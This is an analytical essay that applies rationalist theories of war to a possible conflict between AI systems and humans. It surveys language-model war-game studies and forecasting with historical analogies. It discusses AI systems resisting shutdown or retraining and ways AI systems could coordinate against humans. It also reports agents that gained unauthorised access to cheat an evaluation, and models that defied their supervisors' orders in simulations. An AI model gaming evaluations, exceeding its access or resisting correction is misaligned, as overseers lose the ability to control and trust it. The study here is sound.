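Structural realism explains why states compete for power, but states can compete for decades without fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) argues that anarchy alone can't explain war, because it doesn't explain why two governments that both expect to lose lives and money in a war fail to agree on a less destructive settlement. Anyone who predicts a war between AI systems and humans also has to explain why the two sides would fail to reach such a settlement.

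### Why a deal should beat fighting

Suppose A and B dispute a territory worth 1. If they fight, each has a 50 per cent chance of winning all of it, but the war destroys a fifth of its value. War is therefore worth 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.4, to each side. Each side prefers any division that gives it more than 0.4 to war, so both prefer a division in which A gets between 0.4 and 0.6 and B gets the rest.

A change in relative strength shifts this range but doesn't eliminate it. If A's chance of winning were 0.8, both sides would prefer any share for A between 0.64 and 0.84 to war. So a contest between unequal sides needn't end in war, and the sides don't have to like each other to prefer a deal.

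The model assumes that both sides would rather have half for certain than an even chance of everything or nothing, and that they can divide what they are disputing. Fearon thinks the two sides can usually find some way to divide it. Mafia bosses, for example, have apparently avoided wars by drawing lots for construction contracts. An AI system and humans might well dispute computing power, money and electricity, which are easy to divide.

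When a deal is available, rational parties will fight only if something stops them from finding it or from trusting each other to keep it.

### When both sides expect to win

If A and B each put their own chance of winning at 0.7, each demands at least 0.7 × 0.8, or 0.56, of a territory worth 1. Their demands total 1.12, so no deal can satisfy both. If they are only slightly optimistic and each puts its chance at 0.6, each demands at least 0.48. They can still agree because those demands total 0.96.

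Fearon points out that two rational parties with the same information should reach the same estimate. If they disagree, at least one must know something the other doesn't and have a reason to keep it secret. In 1904 Russia's leaders thought they would almost certainly defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff gave Japan a fifty-fifty chance if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence about Russian weaknesses and knew how much its own army had improved. But the Russians had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and explaining Japan's war plan would have spoiled it. Russia refused to compromise, and Japan attacked.

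Whether bargaining can prevent war depends partly on what the two sides hide from each other. In *Causes of War*, a survey of formal models, Baliga and Sjöström (2024) first consider sides that hide only how much they mind the losses from fighting. If neither gains by striking first, a mediator can propose dividing what they are disputing in proportion to their military strength, and both will accept. If they hide their strength, no bargaining procedure can guarantee peace. A weak side would always claim to be strong, so a strong side can get a larger share only by running some risk of war.

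### When one side is about to grow stronger

Two parties can also fight even when they agree on all the facts. Suppose A and B divide a prize worth 1 in each of two rounds. If they fight in round one, the winner takes both prizes, but the war destroys a fifth of their value. B has a 0.7 chance of winning now, so war is worth 2 × 0.7 × 0.8, or 1.12, to B.

If B keeps the peace, its chance of winning will fall to 0.1 by round two. A sets the terms, so it can then offer B as little as 0.1 × 0.8, or 0.08, which is all B could expect to get by fighting. Even if A gives up the whole of the first prize, peace gives B at most 1.08, so B fights now. If B's chance will fall only to 0.2, peace can give B up to 1.16, and a deal is possible.

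The war leaves both parties worse off. If B received 0.6 in each round, it would have 1.2 instead of the 1.12 it can expect from fighting, and A would have 0.8 instead of 0.48. But once A is stronger, nothing would force A to keep a promise to give B that share. This is a commitment problem, and B's attack is a preventive war, which a party starts to avoid losing relative power.

Fearon stresses that B fights because of the peace it would have to accept later, even if it doesn't fear an attack. In 1914, German leaders expected that Russia would be able to put more pressure on Austria in the Balkans as its army grew, and Russia couldn't credibly promise restraint. Fearon thinks this made Germany more willing to risk war but wasn't enough on its own to cause the war.

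In a pre-emptive war, one party attacks because it expects the other to attack at any moment and because whoever strikes first has an advantage. If striking first gave either side a 0.7 chance of winning, each would need at least a 0.56 share of what is in dispute to hold back. Those shares add up to more than the whole, so no deal would last. Fearon doubts that the advantage is often this large. European leaders apparently had extreme views about the value of striking first in July 1914, but they had already lived at peace for years with the same weapons.

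### Goldstein's three causes

Goldstein applies this theory to strategic AI systems of roughly human-level power whose goals conflict with human ones. He assumes that both sides mostly act rationally, to show that they could go to war even if neither blundered. He thinks three causes of war would be unusually strong between the two sides.

Goldstein expects AI systems and humans to disagree about who would win. Developers measure AI systems with tests, but nobody knows how to turn a percentage of correct answers into a chance of victory. The fighting might take place mainly on computer networks, with weapons that have no track record, and germs that kill people would not harm software. There have also been no wars between AI systems and humans to learn from. Goldstein adds that many people may assume AI systems can only ever be obedient tools. These people would put the human chance of victory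 at 1 and see no reason to bargain.

Goldstein's second cause of war is a shift in power. AI systems improve, sometimes suddenly, as developers use more data and computing power, and they may eventually improve themselves. Humans would then be in B's position. Goldstein also notes that some bargains would shift power. An AI system that accepted an off switch would be weaker in every later dispute, and humans would be weaker if they let it improve itself. Fearon describes the same difficulty between the Soviet Union and Finland in 1939. Stalin wanted some tiny islands to help defend Leningrad, and the Finns refused partly because they thought he would use the islands to demand more.

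The third cause concerns how far a war would spread once it began. Schelling observed that enemies often limit a war by settling on boundaries that are obvious to both, which he called focal points. Examples are a coastline or the difference between nuclear and conventional weapons. Focal points work best if they apply to both sides, so that each can spare the other's civilians to protect its own. AI systems may have no civilians or cities for humans to spare, and their data centres may be in human cities. Goldstein therefore fears that humans and AI systems would end up in total war even if both wanted to avoid it.

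AI systems have no government to lead them into a war, which is an objection to applying the theory to them. Goldstein answers that they might gradually form one. They could begin by going on strike at the companies that employ them, then pool money for shared projects, vote on joint decisions, pay for AI police forces and eventually raise taxes. Even without a government, loosely coordinated systems could fight as guerrillas, most easily in a country with a weak government. Goldstein doesn't estimate how likely any of these developments is.

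### Which premises still need evidence

Goldstein's argument relies on a mechanism that explains why states go to war, not on a general resemblance between AI systems and states. Whether the argument applies to AI systems and humans therefore depends on whether the conditions that make the mechanism work among states also hold between them.

| Premise | Among states | Between AI systems and humans |
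|---|---|---|
| Two sides can fight | Governments command armies | Systems would have to act together against operators who can switch them off |
| They disagree about who would win | Governments hide their strength and plans | Systems would have to hide their abilities from the developers who test them, or one side would have to misjudge the evidence |
| Power is shifting | A rival's economy grows whether or not others like it | Humans decide whether to build stronger systems |
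| Nobody can enforce a deal | No authority stands above governments | Human courts exist, but AI systems can't use them |

Part of Goldstein's case for disagreement doesn't fit his assumption of rationality. He suggests that AI systems and humans may analyse the same data differently, and that humans may be overconfident. Under Fearon's definition, these are limits on rationality, not secrets that a rational party keeps. Fearon suspects that such limits cause more disagreements about strength than secrets do. He knew of no clear case in which leaders concluded from a rival's firmness that they were less likely to win than they had thought. Because this part of Goldstein's forecast relies on limits on rationality, it depends on how particular people and systems reason, and evidence about their situation isn't enough to support it.

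Applying the idea of a power shift to AI systems needs even more care. Humans can stop AI systems from growing stronger by not training better ones, whereas Germany couldn't stop Russia's growth by refusing to fund it. If humans acted as a single decision-maker, they could remove the cause of the war without fighting. But a developer that stops may only give the lead to a competitor.

It is also unclear whether any particular AI system is the rising side. Developers regularly replace their models, and a new model may not share the old one's goals. A system that expects its developer to retire it next year is growing weaker, even if AI as a whole is growing stronger. Suppose it has a 0.05 chance of winning a war now and none later. War is worth 2 × 0.05 × 0.8, or 0.08, to it, so humans could secure peace by offering it any larger share of the first prize. Such a system would be dangerous mainly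 if nobody could make it an offer it believed.

Fearon's work also casts doubt on the importance of focal points. Goldstein models the choice between limited and total war as a stag hunt, in which each side prefers restraint if the other will show it too. Fearon thinks a few states could easily solve a stag hunt by talking to each other, and AI systems can talk as well. Talking wouldn't be enough if the two sides had nothing comparable to offer each other, but they could negotiate an exchange in which, for example, humans spare certain data centres and AI systems spare hospitals.

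Even if every premise holds, the theory doesn't give a probability of war. Fearon accepts that anarchy and secrecy are constant features of international politics, so these conditions can't explain why one dispute ends in war and another doesn't. A forecaster needs to know how large the disagreement or the power shift is. In the two-round example, B fights if its chance of winning will fall below 0.15, and otherwise can accept a deal. Nobody has comparable figures for AI systems and humans.

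### Remedies that pull against each other

Goldstein proposes a remedy for each cause. Better tests of military abilities, research on how AI systems reach decisions, and war games would reduce disagreement about who would win. Limits on how fast AI systems improve would reduce the power shift. He suggests creating focal points by separating military systems from civilian ones or giving AI systems a territory of their own, perhaps Antarctica. He also adapts Szilárd's 1955 proposal that governments publish lists of what they would destroy in response to each attack. A list for a war between humans and AI systems might match each human city with a cluster of computers.

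Some of his other proposals would make it harder for AI systems to unite. Developers could build them in different ways, so that they think differently and coordinate badly, or countries could give them political rights so that they feel loyal to an existing state. These proposals conflict with the idea of an AI territory, which might limit a war but would also give AI systems a base from which to fight one.

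Baliga and Sjöström call the danger of such gifts "Ethelred's trap", after the English king who paid Danish invaders to leave and so made them a bigger threat. They add that a series of small deals may avoid the trap and be safer than war, if wealth adds to power gradually and the recipient can at least keep short-term promises. Applied to AI, this would favour giving a system a little computing power at a time over giving it a continent.

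### Whether AI systems could make better promises than states

Goldstein's case assumes that AI systems would be no better than states at making believable promises. But they might be much better if they could let inspectors examine their code, or alter their own goals so that they no longer wanted to break a deal. A government can't show inspectors what its ministers are thinking or stop a later government from changing course.

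This would matter a great deal, because the preventive war in the two-round example happens only if the side growing stronger can't make a binding promise. If an AI system could guarantee humans 0.6 in round two, humans would have no reason to attack in round one, even if they became no more trustworthy themselves.

Inspecting AI systems would be difficult because inspectors might confirm which model is running without knowing its goals, and they would also have to be sure that no unaltered copy was running elsewhere. A system trying to prove its strength would face the same problem as Japan in 1904, since revealing an advantage can remove it. If the system revealed a flaw in a power grid's software to show that it could win, engineers would fix the flaw.

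The ability to make binding commitments can also cause wars. Baliga and Sjöström repeat Schelling's example of a buyer and a seller who bargain by letter. Each signs a binding final offer before receiving the other's, and because the offers are incompatible, there is no sale. Similarly, in the 1750s Britain and France sent expeditions and built forts in the Ohio valley to strengthen their claims. Neither government wanted a war, but their forces clashed and neither could back down. An AI system that could bind itself to keep the peace could also bind itself to carry out a threat, so whether this ability makes conflict less likely depends on what the system commits to.

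### Salib and Goldstein's game

Salib and Goldstein look for a legal rather than a technical solution. They start from current law, which treats AI systems as property, so police and courts will support a company whose system resists deletion or retraining. The system therefore has a reason to disable both its owner and anyone who would help the owner.

In the model, humans and AI systems each choose whether to attack or ignore the other. Attacking means trying to disempower the other side permanently, so for humans it includes retraining an AI system or switching it off. The model's numbers are only illustrative.

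| | AI systems attack | AI systems ignore |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AI systems 0 |
| Humans ignore | Humans 0, AI systems 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and each gets a payoff of 1,000 instead of the 3,000 it would have had if neither attacked. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it depends on the assumption that attackers have an advantage over defenders. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that the game could instead be a stag hunt or chicken. They chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape. Fearon's doubts about very large first-strike advantages among states are a reason not to treat the prisoner's dilemma as the most likely case without evidence about AI.

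They reject two obvious legal remedies. Punishing AI systems that attack humans would add little deterrence, because the systems already expect humans to shut them down. A right not to be shut down would benefit AI systems only by making humans worse off, and humans couldn't credibly promise to respect it as the systems became more capable.

Salib and Goldstein would instead let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for harm, as corporations can. A contract not to destroy each other would be useless, since a side that had been destroyed could not sue. But courts could enforce ordinary bargains, such as a trade of computing power for a cancer cure. Each bargain would leave both sides a little better off, and over time the gains could become much larger than anything either side could seize.

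Suppose future trade is worth another 3,000 to each side, so that peace is worth 6,000. If the other side ignores, a side now gets 6,000 by ignoring and 5,000 by attacking. If the other side attacks, attacking is still better, because it yields 1,000 and ignoring yields 0. The prisoner's dilemma has become a stag hunt, in which each side should ignore if it thinks the other is more than 50 per cent likely to do the same. If future trade is worth 10,000 instead of 3,000, that threshold falls to about 11 per cent. Trade therefore makes peace possible and easier to reach, but fear that the other side will attack could still lead to war.

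Fearon gives an example that seems to count against this solution. Two gunslingers would each most like to shoot the other in the back, though both prefer peace to a gunfight. Meeting repeatedly doesn't help them, because a dead man can't retaliate. Salib and Goldstein's proposal can avoid this objection because it relies on the threat of losing trade, not on retaliation. A gunslinger has a reason to spare the only doctor in town, but loses that reason if he learns to treat himself.

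The proposal thus depends on how long humans have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein argue that people could remain useful even if AI systems were better at every task. If an AI system's time is worth $1,000 an hour in research, the system gains by paying a person $50 to spend an hour replacing a faulty cable. This shows that trade can benefit both sides, but not that the system would gain more from trade than from taking the land, electricity and computers that humans use. The comparison with war depends on which gain is larger.

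### Humanity as a single player

Salib and Goldstein's model treats all humans as one player and all AI systems as another. Models of war also treat each state as one player, but a state has a government that can decide for it, and humanity doesn't. Salib and Goldstein themselves note that a company that shuts down a disobedient system gets most of the benefit, while everyone shares the risk that the system will retaliate. One company could therefore start a conflict that most people would rather avoid.

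Salib and Goldstein defend treating AI systems as one player by suggesting that there may be only one human-level system at first. Its copies might share its goals and act together, and its success might discourage investment in others. But Amodei says that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, which makes a long period with only one such system less likely. If there were several, some might side with humans. Systems that did exactly what their owners wanted might still fight each other if the owners were enemies.

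The model also leaves out any previous dealings between the two sides. In practice, AI systems would probably already do much of the economy's work, while people ran the power stations and repaired the computers, so an attack by either side would destroy things the attacker needed. If this reduced each side's reward for a successful attack from 5,000 to 2,500, each would do better by keeping the peace, which is worth 3,000, as long as it trusted the other to do the same. If only humans depended on the other side, AI systems would still do better by attacking, and humans would expect that and attack too.

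## Checking predictions about AI systems against experiments and incidents

Claims that AI systems will compete for power as states do, or go to war with humans, have so far rested mainly on theory. Researchers have also tested language models, the text-producing AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, by having them play states and recording their choices. In 2026, some AI agents acted together in ways that nobody had planned. The experiments are easier to interpret than the incidents because researchers control the situation, but a model that plays a state may simply copy what people have written about states.

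### Early simulations

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had eight agents govern imaginary nations for 14 turns. The agents chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks and disarmament to nuclear attack. In each simulation, all eight ran on the same model. They tested five models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in three scenarios, which began with an invasion, a cyberattack or no conflict at all. They ran each combination of model and scenario ten times, for 150 simulations in total.

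Average military capacity rose for every model in every scenario, although the agents could have gained political stability by disarming. Nuclear attacks were rare. In the scenario without an initial conflict, they made up about 0.2 per cent of the actions of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, while GPT-4 and Claude 2 never launched one.

Rivera and colleagues describe the build-up as an arms-race dynamic, but the average would rise in the same way if each of the eight nations favored military spending regardless of what the others did. A better test would be whether a nation armed faster after its rivals had armed.

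No people played this game, but *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared models with experts in a different one. In that study, 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, responded to a fictional crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan. Three OpenAI models then simulated teams in the same crisis, with 80 games for each version of the set-up. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. This count weights all actions equally, including firing on a ship and gathering intelligence. Although GPT-3.5 matched the experts on the most actions, it was more likely than the other two models to fire on Chinese vessels.

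The researchers also told the models that everyone on a team was a strict pacifist, or that everyone was an aggressive sociopath. Neither description made a significant difference. Lamparth and colleagues conclude that the models were bad at representing the people they were supposed to play. The simulated discussions support this conclusion, because the team members hardly ever disagreed. A structural realist might instead take the result as support for the theory, which expects leaders' characters to matter little.

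### Payne's nuclear crises

Developers have long since replaced those models. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both sides announced what they intended to do and then secretly chose one of 30 actions, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The simulation occasionally replaced a choice with a more aggressive one, to represent accidents.

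In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and the accident rule caused it twice after GPT-5.2 had chosen something less extreme. No model chose any of the eight concessions, even when it was losing. After a nuclear threat or attack, the opponent de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

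Some of this behavior resembles that of states in realist theory. The models reasoned about their credibility, and in every game about a shift in power they argued for acting before they lost the chance. Payne counts this as strong support for the theory that such shifts make states take risks. But the instructions had suggested the argument. In one game Claude's reasoning included the words "the scenario explicitly states this opportunity may not come again". Every game also ended with a winner, which may help explain why no model made a concession.

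Other results count against structural realism. In a scenario about the credibility of an alliance, Claude and Gemini escalated to threats of strategic nuclear strikes, and their game ended in 16 turns. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played the same scenario for 40 turns and never went beyond nuclear posturing. Payne concludes that the identity of the players mattered more than their situation.

GPT-5.2 was less restrained in games with a deadline. It lost all four of its games against other models without a deadline, but won six of eight with one, usually by escalating much further. A realist could reply that a deadline is part of a player's situation, and that GPT-5.2's early defeats show what happens to states that hold back. However, the games with deadlines also had different storylines, so Payne can't fully separate the effects of the deadline and the story. With so few games, the differences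 between models are also uncertain.

### Advice on single decisions

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, collected far more data by asking about one decision at a time. They gave eight American and Chinese models 151 scenarios, varied which country the model was advising, and asked each question five times, which produced about 380,000 responses. In a crisis, the models could recommend not escalating, or they could recommend threatening or using either conventional or nuclear force. Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of responses, but they recommended nuclear threats in 8 to 22 per cent.

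These figures look much lower than Payne's partly because they are rates per decision and his is a rate per game. If a game consists of 30 decisions and each has a 2 per cent chance of being a nuclear attack, at least one attack would occur in about 45 per cent of games (1 − 0.98³⁰), which is still less than half of Payne's figure. An opponent who escalates and a contest that somebody must win could account for some of the remaining difference, though the two studies also used different models.

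The country's name made a large difference. In otherwise identical scenarios, the models recommended a nuclear threat or attack an average of 31 per cent of the time when they advised North Korea and 10 per cent when they advised the United States. In a smaller set of responses that the researchers read closely, a quarter of those for China mentioned its policy of never using nuclear weapons first. Jensen and colleagues point out that such differences may be appropriate, since countries have different nuclear policies. Even so, the models were drawing on what they had learned about particular countries as well as on the scenario.

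When asked whether a country should build its own nuclear weapons, the models advised against it at least 99 per cent of the time. A realist would expect some threatened states to build them, as Pakistan and North Korea did. On this question, therefore, the models did not behave like the states in realist theory or like many real states. Their developers' safety training might explain this, or the many texts that argue against the spread of nuclear weapons.

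The researchers repeated a few arms control questions with "none of the above" as an extra option. The models chose it in 14 of 24 responses, and each time they proposed cooperating if certain conditions were met. A player in a stag hunt would behave this way if it wanted to cooperate but didn't yet trust the other side.

The answers were also inconsistent. In the crisis scenarios, a model gave the same answer all five times to only 43 per cent of the questions, so a single alarming response is weak evidence of how a model usually behaves. No experts answered the same questions, so we can't tell whether people would have been more cautious or more consistent.

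### Imitation as a reason for resemblance

Language models learn from text that probably includes histories of the Cold War, the writings of nuclear strategists and realist theory. A model playing the leader of a nuclear power may therefore write what one of those strategists would have written. Rivera and colleagues suggest that scholars of international relations have studied how conflicts escalate more than how they calm down, which may have biased the models towards escalation. They didn't test this idea. Payne similarly notes that much of the Cold War literature treats tactical nuclear weapons as usable.

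If models resemble states because they imitate these texts, the resemblance can support some forecasts. A defence ministry that asks a model for advice in a crisis should expect it to behave roughly as similar models have in similar tests. Such advice could matter even if people make the final decision, as seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised.

But imitation and anarchy are different causes of behavior. A model that plays a state in a game is in no danger of attack, so its choices may tell us little about how it would behave in a different role or with different instructions. If a model threatens nuclear war while playing a president, that is no reason to expect it to hoard computing power while it repairs software. A model's realist reasoning is also not independent evidence for realism, since the model may have learned it from realists.

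Several studies have found that changes in wording affect what models choose. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) had eight models play a game about the sovereignty of Greenland. The models chose an escalatory action, such as economic pressure or leaving the alliance, in 10.7 per cent of rounds. When the instructions primed them for coercion, the figure rose to 28.6 per cent. Instructions that stressed norms reduced escalation.

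Jensen and colleagues report that *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese than in English. The language may change which texts influence the answer, even though the country's military position stays the same.

However, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues in which models sometimes launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders. This counts against the simplest version of the imitation account, in which a model just does what its instructions suggest. The result is still consistent with models imitating the wider literature, which includes many generals who disobey orders.

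### Repeated games that name no states

One way to reduce the influence of this literature is to test models in games that don't involve states. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models are "surprisingly cooperative" in the prisoner's dilemma. In one study, three models cooperated at least as much as a typical human player. In another, GPT-4 stopped cooperating for good after a single betrayal. Much of this work used older models.

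Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros ran tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) and recorded nearly 32,000 decisions. Google's Gemini exploited cooperative opponents. OpenAI's models kept cooperating even with hostile opponents, which greatly reduced their scores. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) also found that models from different developers and generations differ in how they cooperate.

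Cooperation in a repeated game doesn't contradict realism, because selfish players also cooperate when they fear retaliation. The differences between models are more of a problem for the theory, because all the players faced the same incentives. Payne sees strong parallels between these tournaments and his nuclear games, because OpenAI's models tended to be restrained in both and Google's tended to be ruthless. If such tendencies persist across games, a forecaster needs to know both the model and its situation.

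Even in games that don't involve states, a model may be imitating its training data. People have written about the prisoner's dilemma for decades, and a model that recognises the game may repeat the strategy that appears most often in that writing.

### Controls that would separate the two causes

Neutral wording makes a game harder to recognise. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) used a 100-round prisoner's dilemma in which the actions were called "blue" and "yellow" and the instructions mentioned neither prisoners nor betrayal. Each player got 3 points if both chose blue and 1 if both chose yellow. If they chose differently, the one who chose yellow got 4 and the other got 0. The instructions also told the model that it was a human with a limited ability to work out the best strategy. That makes sense in a study of whether models can reproduce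 human behaviour, but a test of anarchy should leave it out because it encourages the model to imitate people.

Researchers can also change the payoffs while keeping the story the same. Two models could play rival nuclear powers first in a prisoner's dilemma and then in a stag hunt, where disarming is the better choice for a player that trusts the other to disarm. A model that responds to the payoffs would disarm more often in the stag hunt, while one that copies the Cold War arms race would arm in both games.

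In 2023 Lorè and Heydari varied both the game and the story around it, telling models, for example, that they were engaged in diplomacy or dealing with a casual friend. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that GPT-3.5 was highly sensitive to the story and showed little grasp of the game's structure, which Llama 2 and GPT-4 understood better. Whether the story or the structure matters more may therefore differ between models.

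Testing different models is also useful, but disagreement between them is more informative than agreement, which is weak evidence because they have learned from many of the same texts. Rivera and colleagues also tested GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the later training that makes it safer and better at following instructions. Nuclear attacks made up about 7 per cent of GPT-4-Base's actions, while the ordinary GPT-4 launched none. Both versions were in the same position, so the later training must have caused most of the difference.

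| Change to the experiment | If the situation drives the behaviour | If imitation drives it |
|---|---|---|
| Replace states and weapons with neutral words | Little change | The behaviour changes |
| Keep the story but make restraint pay better | More restraint | Little change |
| Add an authority that reliably stops attacks, in neutral words | Less arming | Little change |
| Use a model with different training | Little change | The behaviour may change |

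None of these changes is decisive on its own. For example, a model with different training might behave differently because it is worse at working out its incentives. The most convincing evidence for the state analogy would come from a game described in neutral words in which several models seek more power when nobody protects them than when somebody does. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) has the related aim of directly testing how models respond to the structural features that matter in international relations theory.

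### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and OpenAI then paused part of its training. Nobody had asked the agents to play the role of states. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that agents that were supposed to be isolated had cooperated on a large scale to cheat in an evaluation, and that some had risked failing their own tasks to help the group. The agents seem to have attacked mainly to try to understand how the evaluation was scored.

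This looks more like students sharing answers during an exam than like rivalry between states. The agents had no reason to fear one another, since one agent's success in the evaluation took nothing away from the others.

The agents that took risks for the group don't fit realist theory well. A realist might call the agents allies against a common opponent, the scoring system, but in realist theory allied states remain wary of each other and put their own survival first. Still, failing an evaluation is much less serious than losing a war, so we can infer little from the agents' generosity about what they would do if they expected one another to delete them.

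The agents gained access that nobody had given them, as people who worry about power-seeking predict, but they seem to have wanted it to get a better score. Instrumental convergence can explain this even if the agents had no rivals. Anarchy can't easily explain it, because OpenAI had authority over the agents and they were trying to get around its rules. In the other incidents that Garton Ash reports, which also involved agents from Anthropic and Meta, the agents likewise escaped the limits of a test rather than fighting one another.

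The attack matters more for the prediction that AI systems and humans may fight. Goldstein's argument requires AI systems to act together to some degree, and these agents did so without anyone telling them to, which makes that premise more plausible. His argument also requires AI systems to have lasting goals that conflict with human goals, and cheating in an evaluation is weak evidence that they do.

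### Agreement and disagreement with the state analogy

The state analogy predicts the behaviour of AI models best when the models play states. In these experiments, models have built up their forces, made threats and refused to back down, as realists would expect. But models that were only imitating states would behave in much the same way, so these results should raise our confidence in the analogy only slightly. The results are more useful for predicting how a model would advise a government.

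The evidence against the analogy is harder to dismiss. In the games, models in the same position behaved very differently, although under structural realism position should matter more than character. The models also almost never advised a state to build nuclear weapons. Outside the games, the agents in the largest incident helped one another. This shows that AI systems don't always compete when they escape supervision, but it doesn't show how they would behave if their goals conflicted.

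A fairer test would use agents from several developers that need the same scarce computing resources and can interfere with one another's work, with nobody to stop them. If the agents shared the resources, that would be strong evidence against the prediction that AI systems will compete for power.

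## Turning several analogies into one forecast

A forecaster who has checked several historical cases still has to combine them. People reasoning informally tend to rely on just one, and the best-studied examples of this come from American foreign policy.

### How a single case takes over

In *Analogies at War* (1992), the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong studied how President Lyndon Johnson's government decided in 1965 to bomb North Vietnam and send ground troops to the South. Officials compared Vietnam with Munich, where Britain and France gave in to Hitler in 1938, with the Korean War, and with Dien Bien Phu, where Vietnamese communists defeated the French in 1954. Khong concluded that Korea influenced the decision most. Officials took it to show that the United States could save the South from the North but must not provoke China, whose troops had entered the Korean War as American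 forces approached the Chinese border. Khong thought this helped explain why Johnson intervened but rejected the heavier attacks some advisers wanted.

George Ball, a senior State Department official, objected to comparing South Vietnam with South Korea, which had had a stable government and had been openly invaded across a border. He thought the French defeat in Vietnam was the better guide. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, answered with a memo on how the American position differed from the French one. Both men could find flaws in an analogy whose conclusion they opposed, so debating one analogy at a time mostly tests how skilfully people can object.

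The historian Ernest May had described the same habit in *"Lessons" of the Past* (1973), arguing that policymakers usually take the first case that comes to mind without looking for others or asking how it might mislead them. When North Korea invaded the South in 1950, Harry Truman thought of Manchuria, Ethiopia and Austria, where aggressors had gone unpunished in the 1930s. American officials had earlier judged that Korea had little strategic value, but Truman quickly decided to defend it.

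Robert Jervis explained in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) why some cases come to mind easily. People learn most from events they lived through, especially early in adult life, and from events that greatly affected their country. They also remember what happened better than why it happened. A leader may therefore remember that appeasement failed without asking whether it would have failed against someone other than Hitler.

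Researchers who study AI may be prone to this too. *跨越核技术类比陷阱* (Su and Jia, 2025), a Chinese critique of the nuclear analogy, points out that several prominent scholars of AI and international security, including Payne, had spent years studying nuclear weapons. Su and Jia think this background makes the comparison come naturally to them. They also object that nuclear weapons are a very unusual case, because few other technologies have changed international politics so much by themselves. AI is exceptional too, so the analogy compares two outliers. For how AI spreads, Su and Jia prefer a comparison with solar power, which many people can adopt and adapt without central control.

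Even irrelevant details can bring a historical case to mind. In an experiment Thomas Gilovich published in 1981, students read about a small democracy threatened by a hostile neighbour and advised the United States on what to do. One version alluded to the Second World War, with a briefing in Winston Churchill Hall and refugees fleeing in boxcars. The other alluded to the Vietnam War, with a briefing in Dean Rusk Hall and refugees fleeing in small boats. The crisis was otherwise the same, but students who read the first version recommended stronger intervention. They didn't rate the crisis as more similar to the Second World War, so we can't find out which analogies have influenced forecasters just by asking them. A question about "a Manhattan Project for AI" might likewise get a different answer from one about "a large government AI programme".

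### Structured analogies

Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, proposed a way to discipline this kind of reasoning. (J. Scott Armstrong, a marketing scholar, is not the Armstrong who modelled AI races.) Armstrong and Green (2017), in *Forecasting Methods and Principles*, describe the procedure, which has five steps:

1. An administrator writes a description of the situation, lists its possible outcomes and sends both to about ten experts.
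2. Each expert lists past situations that were similar.
3. The expert rates how similar each one is to the present situation.
4. The expert matches the outcome of each past situation to one of the possible outcomes.
5. The administrator notes the outcome that each expert's top-rated analogy implies. The most common one is the forecast.

Suppose ten experts consider whether two companies will settle a dispute. If six experts' closest analogies ended in a settlement and the other four experts' ended in court, the forecast is a settlement. The rule ignores the experts' other analogies and produces a single outcome rather than a probability.

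The procedure addresses some of the faults that May and Khong found. Experts have to look for more than one case and commit to ratings that others can examine. The administrator, not the expert, turns the ratings into a forecast, which makes it harder to choose a conclusion first and an analogy afterwards. But an expert who knows how each case ended can still give higher ratings to the cases that support a preferred conclusion. To reduce this risk, the administrator could have one group rate the similarity and another match the outcomes.

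### Green's tests on eight conflicts

Green and Armstrong tested the method on eight real conflicts, most of them disguised so that people wouldn't recognise them. Participants read a description and chose the decision they thought most likely from a short list. The conflicts included a nurses' pay dispute, a threatened strike by American football players, a hostile takeover of a telephone company and a 1975 confrontation between Iraq and Syria over the waters of the Euphrates.

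Green also tested two other methods on the same conflicts. In *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2005), he asked game theorists for predictions and had students act out the conflicts. Each student received a role and a description of the situation, and they negotiated until they reached a decision, usually in less than an hour. Their decision was the forecast.

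| Method | Forecasters | Correct forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing at random | None | 28% |
| Unaided judgement | Students | 31% |
| Unaided judgement | Experts | 32% |
| Knowledge of game theory | Game theorists | 31% |
| Structured analogies | Experts | 46% |
| Structured analogies, with at least two analogies and direct experience of the closest | Experts | 60% |
| Role-play | Students | 62% |

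Unaided experts did poorly in the table, and neither experience nor confidence was a sign of greater accuracy. *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green and Armstrong, 2004) reports that experts with at least five years' experience were slightly less accurate than those with less, at 29 per cent against 36. A press release from INFORMS, an operations research society, reports that experts were right in 28 per cent of their high-confidence forecasts and 41 per cent of their low-confidence ones (*Don’t Trust Experts’ Forecasts, O.R. Study Says*, 2007).

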